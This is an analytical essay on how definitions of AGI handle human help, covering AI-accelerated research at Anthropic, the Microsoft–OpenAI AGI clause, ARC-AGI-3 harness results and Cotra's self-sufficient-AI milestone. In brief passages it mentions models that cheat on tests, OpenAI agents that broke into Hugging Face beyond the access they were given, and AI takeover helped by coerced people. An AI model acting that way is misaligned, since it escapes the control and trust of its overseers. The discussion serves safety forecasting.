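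METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled suggests that this has happened there. On the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the increase since October 2025 is 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from using the models as research assistants. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic is therefore still below a threshold of full automation, although its models are improving almost twice as fast as before.

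Some thresholds are instead based on the speed of progress, regardless of who does the work. OpenAI's is a fivefold rate of progress, and Anthropic's policy sets one for "dramatic acceleration". METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, based on her reading of the report and the policy.

Whether that is right depends on fairly small differences. In September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its research speed. thezvi lists the estimates since then: at least 1.5x in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7x in that for a later Haiku model, and about 1.9x once METR included models that Anthropic hasn't released. The interval around METR's figure includes 2x. A company that judged itself only by its public models would have reached a lower estimate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,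 research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

The estimate has its own weaknesses. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to "well-specified tasks" that a program or a language model can grade. If so, the estimate misses the same kinds of work as the tests on which agents do best, and the rejected NeurIPS projects suggest that this gap is real. Anthropic also redacted much of the report, so outsiders can't check how METR separated the effect of AI from other causes. METR is confident, however, that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

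Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Even if they are right, the company isn't moving 12 times as fast, because experiments still take computing power and time. A threshold based on how much AI helps individual researchers, such as OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, could therefore be crossed long before the pace of research changed much.

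Crossing a threshold also now commits Anthropic to less. In February 2026 the company adopted version 3.0 of its policy, which thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes as a plan that the company can change at any time, not a set of commitments. McCandlish has promised a report on how Anthropic measures up to the policy.

A speed threshold also doesn't measure whether anyone understands what the models are doing. A laboratory where a thousand researchers direct their agents closely and one where the agents mostly direct each other could both progress at twice the old rate. The researchers in the first would have a better chance of noticing that a model had started to cheat on its tests. To tell the two laboratories apart, an evaluator would have to measure how often people intervene and what happens when they don't.

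## Contracts and public claims that turn on the word AGI

For several years, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. The two companies therefore needed a definition that would hold up in a dispute between them.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces this restriction through later agreements. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI said its own board would decide when that had happened.

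The 2019 contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system", so it would have been harder to argue that a collection of specialist programs met it.

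Human help matters under this wording, but "highly" doesn't specify how much is allowed. Microsoft could have argued that a system whose work people had to correct wasn't highly autonomous, and OpenAI could have answered that managers correct employees' work too. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". Microsoft accepted it because it was so far behind in AI. OpenAI executives also reportedly discussed declaring that they had achieved AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. That would have been hard to defend, since programming is one occupation and the contract's definition covered most economically valuable work.

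A 2023 agreement reportedly contained a financial test for AGI. According to The Information, as quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Futurism describes this as a separate category called "sufficient AGI", so the financial test may have existed alongside the older definition.

A profit test does not measure how much human help a system needs. Suppose 50 million office workers use a drafting tool, check everything it writes, and each bring its maker $200 of profit a year. The tool would make $10 billion in profit a year and reach $100 billion in ten years. A system that needs no help could fail the same test if competitors forced its price down to its cost. The test concerns the ability to generate profits, so somebody would have had to forecast them.

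### The expert panel and what replaced it

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through the Azure cloud. Microsoft would also have rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.

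Other terms also depended on the panel. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or 2030, whichever came first. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration, it would have to stay within a limit on computing power.

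The panel took away OpenAI's power to decide alone. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies didn't disclose the panel's members, criteria or definition of AGI. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the panel would accept a system that needs correction.

The answer could have been worth billions of dollars. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If that revenue were $50 billion a year, the payments would be $10 billion a year. In the earlier example of a ten-step job, allowing a reviewer to fix most errors brought the milestone forward by nine months. If the panel had allowed the same help, OpenAI would have saved $7.5 billion, and Microsoft would have had reason to object because it would have lost the same amount.

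This revenue share no longer depends on AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison infers from the new wording that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. Two months before the announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI had jointly said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged.

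OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the panel, the research methods or the limit on computing power. A verdict on AGI might still affect Microsoft's access to the research methods until 2030, unless the full contract removed that condition too. Whether a system needs human help no longer affects the revenue payments or the licence to models and products.

### Amazon's $35 billion

A second large investment seemed for a while to depend on AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (February 2026) relayed a report by The Information about terms still under negotiation. Amazon would invest $15 billion up front and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing.

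The companies signed two days later. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to investors, doesn't mention AGI. It describes Amazon's obligation to buy the remaining shares once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed in the United States. Amazon could also buy them at any earlier time, and the obligation would lapse at the end of 2028.

The public copy of the agreement leaves out what the milestone was. GeekWire treats the link to AGI as speculation and quotes Altman's remark on CNBC that "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". The remark is evidence against the link but doesn't rule it out, because it describes deals like Microsoft's, in which AGI would end an investor's rights. Amazon's milestone would instead trigger a payment.

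By August the point no longer mattered in practice, because Amazon had paid the whole $35 billion. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, notes that OpenAI hadn't gone public and implies that unnamed milestones had released the money. But Amazon was free to buy at any time, so the payment isn't evidence that OpenAI had met a milestone, let alone reached AGI. The wording is still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether human help would have mattered.

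### A vending machine and a viral app

Public claims that AGI has arrived don't need a panel's approval, and several have used standards much lower than the charter's. Around the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. METR's Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, writing that the model couldn't yet do some useful things, such as run a vending machine at a profit.

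One such failure can't refute a claim about "most" work, since a system could fail with vending machines and still do most jobs. Cotra makes a stronger point when she attributes the failures to missing abilities, including learning on the job and flexible long-term memory. She doubts that a better prompt or harness would fully make up for them. Their absence would explain why agents surpass experts on one-shot tasks but do worse than people on long, open-ended projects.

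Ball's claim is easier to defend if a person may fill those gaps. An owner who reminded the model every morning what had sold and which supplier had overcharged would be remembering for it, like the finance manager who repeated her instructions every month. Cotra doesn't much want to argue about the label, which she thinks "practically begs to be watered down". She prefers to forecast AI that could survive without any people.

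In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. R&D World reports that his example was an agent whose app catches on, is briefly worth a billion dollars and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

The two statements are consistent because a viral app requires only one success. Suppose 100,000 agents each release an app with a 1 in 50,000 chance of going viral. The chance that at least one succeeds is

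1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000 ≈ 86%

Yet 99.998% of such apps fail. Building a company like Nvidia takes years of decisions that depend on each other, so a system with a high failure rate could not do it. Huang's standard does not require an AI to be reliable or to do a wide range of work. It also doesn't specify whether people may come up with the app, pick the best version or answer the customers.

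Around the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there". The figure could mean that AI had most of the necessary abilities or that he was mostly persuaded. But he did say he expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, though with uneven abilities.

Brockman's description doesn't mention human help, but his example includes some. An engineer at OpenAI gave the AI a design document, and the AI wrote the program, added monitoring and kept improving the program until it was what he wanted. The engineer decided what to build and judged the result, which fits a definition that lets people specify the task and check it. The AI did much more than Ball's critics would have credited Claude Opus 4.5 with, but this was one task set by one software expert.

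### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Brockman told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He stressed Astra's ability to operate a user's computer. He told the newsletter Stratechery, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Huang posted "AGI has arrived".

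AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang's post is especially hard to interpret because, by the standard he used in March, AGI had arrived six months earlier. Nvidia also sells the chips that such models run on and is a major partner of OpenAI.

Brockman's standard from the spring can at least be roughly checked. The AGI Society lists results reported by OpenAI, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores make it doubtful that Astra can do almost any computer task alone, though they don't show what share of ordinary work it can do, because hard test tasks aren't a fair sample of what people do at a computer. The claim is more plausible if a person catches and redoes the failures.

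Altman was less attached to the term than OpenAI's president, and had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before. According to The Decoder, he had also played the term down in August 2025, two months before OpenAI signed the agreement under which a verdict that AGI had been reached would have changed Microsoft's rights.

Two Australian researchers disputed Brockman's claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such examples would refute a claim that Astra matches all human abilities, but not a claim based on the charter, since few people are paid for what an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thinks there is no stable definition to judge the claim by. She asks under what conditions, and with what tools, memory or other scaffolding, OpenAI's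 phrase "generally smarter than humans" is meant to apply.

Some researchers would say AGI arrived years before Astra, and others would say it hasn't arrived yet. In Musser's Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas says, "We got AGI when we started to have language". He separates generality from level of ability, so early language models could be general while performing poorly. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI research, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet.

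Goertzel, whose book brought the term AGI into use, has tried Astra. He finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His report describes how much Astra helps him, so it is weak evidence about what Astra could do without him.

### Two scores on the same games

Brockman pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-3 therefore removes a kind of human help found in most work tests, including METR's tasks and GDPval, where a person writes the request.

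ARC Prize had tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. An AI's score depends on how its number of actions compares with this baseline, so a system that solves a level by trying everything scores lower than one that understands it quickly.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning between requests, and it uses "compaction", which condenses a long history instead of cutting off its beginning.

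| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning mostly helps in the Standard harness and makes almost no difference in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where Astra, with the adapter and no reasoning, beats its best Standard score by 34 points. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. The pattern suggests that memory was the main thing holding Astra back in the Standard harness.

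OpenAI had described the mechanism in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared too. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth.

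Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that the older model's figure came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times the older model's score instead of thirteen. Of the 92 points between the two headline figures, the change of model accounts for 55 and the change of harness for 37. This split depends on which change is counted first, because the older model would also have scored higher with the adapter used for Astra's 99.9%.

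### Whether the harness counts as help

No person intervenes while Astra plays with either harness, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% measures what software adds, not human correction. The dispute is over how much of that software counts as part of the system.

OpenAI argues for including the adapter because customers get the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, and nobody built them for these games. The human players also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a harness that erases the model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage they didn't have. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system with its built-in tools, so they would presumably accept the adapter.

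ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide what to write down. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Its evaluators also can't see the reasoning the adapter preserves. The foundation will publish both scores from now on, since they measure different things.

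For a definition that depends only on whether people helped during the work, 99.9% is the better figure, because an engineer set up the memory once and nobody had to remind Astra of anything afterwards. For comparing companies' models, 62.7% is better. The answer would change if the harness contained knowledge of the games, such as a rule that keys open doors, because part of the score would then come from the engineer who added it.

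A third setup makes the boundary less clear. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote programs for individual games, such as a maze solver and a model of guard patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no way to run code. But people supplied only a place to run programs, and Astra decided which ones to write.

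ARC Prize warned from the start that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is good evidence that Astra learns such games as efficiently as humans do, but "any skill" covers much more than such games.

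The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they are short. Human testers attempted about nine in a 90-minute session. A high score therefore can't show whether a system could close a company's books every month without someone to catch its mistakes.

### A first stage under close supervision

The research firm Forrester reached a firmer conclusion than ARC Prize because it used a lower threshold. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that can autonomously pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent.

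At the "competent" stage, a system works effectively within one domain "under close supervision". It carries out related tasks over several days, recognises gaps in its knowledge but doesn't reliably fill them, and improves its actions through self-criticism. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges that Astra barely meets this standard. Astra retains what it learns only for a single session, and it doesn't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

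The supervised stage doesn't fit well under Forrester's own definition of AGI, because a closely supervised system that works in one domain isn't acting autonomously across domains. A reader who applied the general definition could therefore say that AGI hasn't arrived. The firm places Astra short of the "independent" stage and asks its clients what they would do if that stage came next year. So whether Forrester's milestone has been reached depends on whether the definition allows close supervision.

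Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Forrester mentions the 62.7% score together with the software libraries Astra wrote for itself during play, but ARC Prize observed those libraries in PRO-LONG, where Astra could run code, and not in the Standard harness that produced the score. Forrester also says stage one arrived a year earlier than anyone had thought possible, although its own forecast was 2026 to 2030.

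Still, unlike Huang and Brockman, Forrester published its criteria 13 months before applying them, and those criteria include a rule about supervision. Anyone who thinks the threshold is too low can point to the phrase they object to.

### Tests that nobody has given Astra

The AGI Society, an association of researchers who have long worked on broadly capable AI, compared Astra with tests that others had proposed over several decades. These included Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a test in which a robot attends university. The society stresses that researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

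The evidence for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, a test of whether a system can create something its designers can't account for, comes from earlier GPT models rather than Astra. Nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities. Brockman's "we're there" therefore goes beyond the published evidence, even if one accepts every test as a sign of AGI.

The society raises the same issue about OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only put it into a form that a computer can check and verified it. The solution looked like further support for the AGI claims because OpenAI announced it within days of them, but abilities spread over several systems don't add up to one general system, as with Mollick's count of the Metaculus tests.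 Someone also has to choose which system gets which job.

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had set for AI to complete by the end of 2027. They would count success on eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing a legal brief without invented cases, and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof and its ARC-AGI-3 score are relevant to two of these tasks, but neither fully tests the task.

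Three of the tasks explicitly limit human help. The AI must write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, each with "little or no human involvement". The list has no general rule about human help, but a system must complete at least one of these three tasks to meet the threshold, because passing the other seven would leave it one short.

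Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair for these three, because very few people could do any of them, and most definitions of AGI compare the machine with a typical or skilled person. Allowing a human co-author wouldn't be a good way to make the book task easier, since a gifted novelist could then pass with the help of a mediocre model. It would be better to keep the limit on help and ask for a book that an ordinary publisher would accept.

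## Self-sufficient AI and whether thresholds should allow human help

Marcus and Brundage limit human involvement in three of their ten tasks, while Ajeya Cotra's preferred milestone allows none at all. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines this milestone as a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. The population includes the chips the systems run on, and the power plants, factories and robots that keep those chips working.

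Once people are gone, none of the five kinds of human help remains. Few employers would require software to meet this standard, but Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before it could sustain itself would also end its own existence. Her definition still allows everything people did beforehand, so the AIs may inherit power stations, trained models and textbooks.

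Cotra notes that her definition resembles one that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in 2025. In Coinlive's translated account, Buterin's AGI is an AI powerful enough to continue civilisation by itself if all humans disappeared and it had been uploaded into a robot body. He admits that this would be very hard to measure. His definition concerns only ability because it assumes the robot body, whereas Cotra's requires enough robots to exist already. An AI could therefore meet Buterin's definition for years while human crews still kept the power on. Buterin reserves the term "superintelligence" for AI so capable that human involvement adds nothing, as is now true in chess.

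### Power, chips and spare parts

The AIs would first have to stay switched on. Machines wear out, so robots would have to maintain and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings that house the chips.

Making copies is harder. At first the AIs could compress themselves into smaller models and fit more of them on the same hardware. Once they could compress themselves no further, they would need more chips, data centres and power stations. Making the chips would require mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, and etching the wafers with lithography machines.

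To continue indefinitely, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science well beyond what people know today. The definition therefore includes most of the physical work that other definitions leave out. It also avoids the problem that "most economically valuable work" keeps changing as machines take over tasks and people move to other work.

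### Two forecasts 40 years apart

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, gives a median estimate of 50 years. He sees a less than 10% chance of it happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of it never happening.

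Cotra and Lee disagree less about AI's intelligence than about robots. According to Cotra, Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. But he doubts that robots will soon match human hands, which have many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. He also stresses durability, since a human body can work for decades and repairs many of its own injuries. As a caution, he cites a delivery robot that he saw working well on a university campus six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

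Cotra replies that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, and that their control software probably limits them more than their hardware does. If so, better AI would make the existing designs useful, and the remaining limit would be the number of robots.

For a rough sense of how much durability matters, suppose factories make 10,000 robots this year and double their output every year. If the robots never wore out, there would be about ten million after ten years. If each lasted only a week, fewer than 100,000 would be working then, and it would take almost seven more years to reach ten million. Even this slower growth assumes factories keep doubling production of a robot that breaks within a week, and Lee doubts such a robot would make economic sense.

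Lee's other argument is about tacit knowledge, the skills that experienced workers have but nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to have trained AI on much of this knowledge before then, because automating those jobs would be profitable, and expects AI to become better at learning by trial and error. Her first reply depends on companies automating the work while AI can still learn from the experts. If companies leave the rarest jobs to people, as Lee expects, AI would have no practice at the tasks that would halt production if nobody could do them.

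Cotra also allows for a route that needs few robots, in which a superintelligent AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this route might take decades too. Having two routes makes Cotra's forecast harder to check, because slow progress in robotics would count against only one of them.

### Ability, deployment and control

Even if AI could run every power station, the AI population would not be self-sufficient while people still ran them all. Cotra calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it. People who expect a long delay between ability and deployment disagree with her about something important, and a definition based on ability alone would hide that disagreement.

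The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect such delays. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, they argued that no threshold of ability brings sudden effects by itself, because companies first have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to settle the rules. This took decades with electricity and computers. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had clearly worked once it exploded and changed world politics immediately. They expect the arrival of AGI to be neither visible nor immediately important.

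Kapoor and Narayanan's second argument separates capability, which is how well a system solves tasks, from power, which is how far it can change its environment. They reject the idea that humanity can't stay in control beyond some level of capability, because people decide how much access and autonomy to give a system. They expect businesses to want oversight for their own reasons, and look to regulation where that isn't enough.

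They also object to definitions that test a system in isolation to judge what it would do in the economy. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Cotra's definition avoids this objection because it explicitly describes the state of the world. Both sides think a laboratory test isn't enough, but they disagree about how long deployment takes.

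Cotra's reply in Planned Obsolescence covers only the AI industry. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption there by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. AI companies are keen on new technology and are already automating their own research. They could buy or build parts of the supply chain that move too slowly, and earlier AI systems would already be in place for newer ones to replace. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen expects the adoption of strong AI in general to take more than a year or two but less than 40 years.

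The choice between these views changes the date more than almost anything else. If the necessary abilities exist in 2034, a two-year delay puts a self-sufficient population in 2036, which fits Cotra's forecast. A delay of two to four decades, the time American factories needed to benefit from electricity, puts it between 2054 and 2074, close to Lee's median.

The evidence so far supports Cotra on AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude came to lead, under supervision, about a quarter of the company's research within months, far faster than factories adopted electric motors. But that work happens on computers inside one company. Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly to repair machines, which is harder to automate. "A couple of years" is therefore plausible for research but much more speculative for the rest of the supply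 chain, including chip factories, mines and power stations.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about control has weaknesses too. The company that He and colleagues studied reduced human review as AI wrote more of its code, so business incentives don't reliably preserve human oversight. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access that nobody had given them. A capable enough system can gain some power by itself, which makes power less of a design choice than Kapoor and Narayanan assume.

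Human oversight can also become a formality. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan described AI to which chief executives might delegate most big decisions about running a company. The post objects that such a system would be AGI, or almost AGI, even if it were only allowed to give advice. The executive would still have the authority to refuse the advice, but might no longer be able to tell when to refuse it.

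Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI able to improve itself without limit could cause sudden changes, and they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or the reverse. Their argument is a good reason to measure how heavily AI research still depends on people, whatever one thinks of the term AGI.

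### When a few people remain

Cotra expects an ambiguous period before AI becomes self-sufficient. AIs would do most of the research and many robots would be working, but people would still do some tasks, and nobody could be sure how replaceable those people were without removing all of them.

This uncertainty may itself be dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the dangers of the AGI race between states come largely from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, which makes miscalculation more likely. A government that couldn't tell whether a rival's AI still depended on people would face a similar problem.

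Cotra wants to replace the yes-or-no question with an estimate of how many people the AI population still needs. Researchers would map the whole production chain to make this estimate, then track how the number falls. She guesses that it is tens of millions today. Cotra and Lee also discussed an intermediate milestone in which a thousand unskilled people, wearing cameras and earpieces, do whatever physical work the AI tells them to. Lee thinks such an arrangement could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but with far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

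His reason is that the remaining work would be scattered. Suppose AI now depends on 50 million people and robots take over 99% of what each of them does. The remaining work would occupy 500,000 people full time, if they could be wherever it came up. But somebody has to be at a mine in Chile when a robot gets stuck, and somebody else has to climb a telephone pole. The number of people needed could fall much more slowly than the total hours they work.

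The number of people needed to sustain an AI population matters for safety long before it reaches zero. Cotra points out that once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough. She also thinks AI could take over while still depending on people for physical tasks. Waiting for full self-sufficiency before adopting safeguards would therefore be too late.

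### The case for testing without help

Every definition of AGI has to set how much human help to allow, and requiring self-sufficiency is an extreme case. The simplest argument for excluding human correction is that a good result can then be credited to the machine rather than to someone who fixed its work.

Cotra makes this precise in a later post on Planned Obsolescence by asking what would happen to output if the people left. In farming, output would fall to zero, because tractors and harvesters can't run a farm without people. "Adequacy" is the point at which machines can first produce anything alone. At "parity", removing the AI reduces output more than removing the people does. At "supremacy", removing the people increases output. She had earlier defined the full automation of AI research as the point at which firing the technical staff slows progress by less than 25%.

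In the earlier example, a software company completes 100 projects a year with the engineers alone, 110 with the AI alone and 2,000 with both together, which shows how far apart these milestones can be.

| Milestone | Projects the AI must finish alone | Reached at 110? |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | More than 0 | Yes |
| Parity | More than 100 | Yes |
| Less than 25% lost | More than 1,500 | No |
| Supremacy | More than 2,000 | No |

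The Automated Coder is parity applied to software engineers. Cotra guesses that AI will reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. A forecaster who expects "AI that does research without people" could therefore mean a milestone about two years away or one about five years away. Cotra observes that when a milestone is only a few years off, changing its definition can easily double or triple the forecast time to reach it.

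A second argument for unaided tests is that needing even a little human work limits how far a system can scale. At research parity, Cotra expects the equivalent of millions of researchers in place of today's thousands. If each of a million AI researchers needed five minutes of human help a day, providing it would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. The supply of human help would then determine how much research gets done, even though five minutes looks negligible in a test of one agent.

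Some dangers also arise only when an AI can operate without people. An AI that depends on people can't survive their extinction, and the workers it relies on can stop it by refusing to work. Testing the AI without human help is the natural way to check whether that protection has been lost.

However, unaided tests can make a dangerous system look safe. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money entirely by itself with one that fails unless its user gives a simple approval. The two get very different results in a test without people, even though they pose similar risks if any user can click "approve". An evaluator can fix this by replacing the user with a script that always answers yes. If the second agent then succeeds, it never needed a person's judgment, and the evaluator should count it as unaided. This doesn't work when a person contributes one real idea, such as a way around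 an obstacle when the agent couldn't find one.

Unaided tests can also be unrealistic. Cotra thinks current agents would get stuck within weeks if they had to do AI research alone, but she isn't certain, because nobody would hand over research to AI that was barely adequate. AI may cross a threshold without anyone noticing if companies have no reason to test for it.

### The case for allowing correction

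Human workers also have supervisors, reviewers and editors, and people still consider them able to do their jobs. A test that forbids correction requires a machine to work more independently than employers expect of most staff.

Several groups that design AI for research treat human review as a normal part of the work. At the highest level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent plans and runs experiments by itself while a researcher occasionally reads its report and changes the priorities. The guide describes this review as integral to that level, not as a drop to a lower one.

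*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) gives two reasons for human involvement in mathematics. A successful result often needs rewriting before anyone can publish it, and an agent that is stuck may need a mathematician to work out why. When the agent is stuck, the system writes a readable report on the problem, the mathematician adds a hint or a correction, and the system continues from where it stopped. Such help can cost much less than the complete redo that the break-even rule assumes.

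If companies deploy AI with human review, a test that includes human review better predicts the results they will get. *UpBench* (2025) summarises Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson's argument for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together so that evaluators can measure how much the AI adds to human work. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) acknowledges the practical difficulties but argues that they can be overcome and matter less than the need to develop AI that works with people. Harm from AI also often involves a person using it, which is why AI companies base their biological thresholds on what a novice can do with a model.

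The main difficulty with allowing human help is that the score depends on the person helping. In chess, a human player with a computer can draw against another computer by playing every move their own computer suggests, so the pair's result doesn't measure the human's skill. If a strong player used a weak program, the result would reveal little about the program. People also differ in how much they rely on a system, and *UpBench* cites research in which letting people give feedback could lower their trust even when accuracy improved.

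Evaluators can deal with part of this by testing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *CentaurEval* (2025) goes further and selects coding tasks that neither can do well alone. The tasks have complicated real-world requirements, which are hard for the models, and a lot of repetitive detail, which makes doing them by hand inefficient. This is a sensible way to measure the value of cooperation, but a task no longer qualifies once a model can do it well alone. Anyone who used such tasks to define AGI would have to keep replacing them as models improved.

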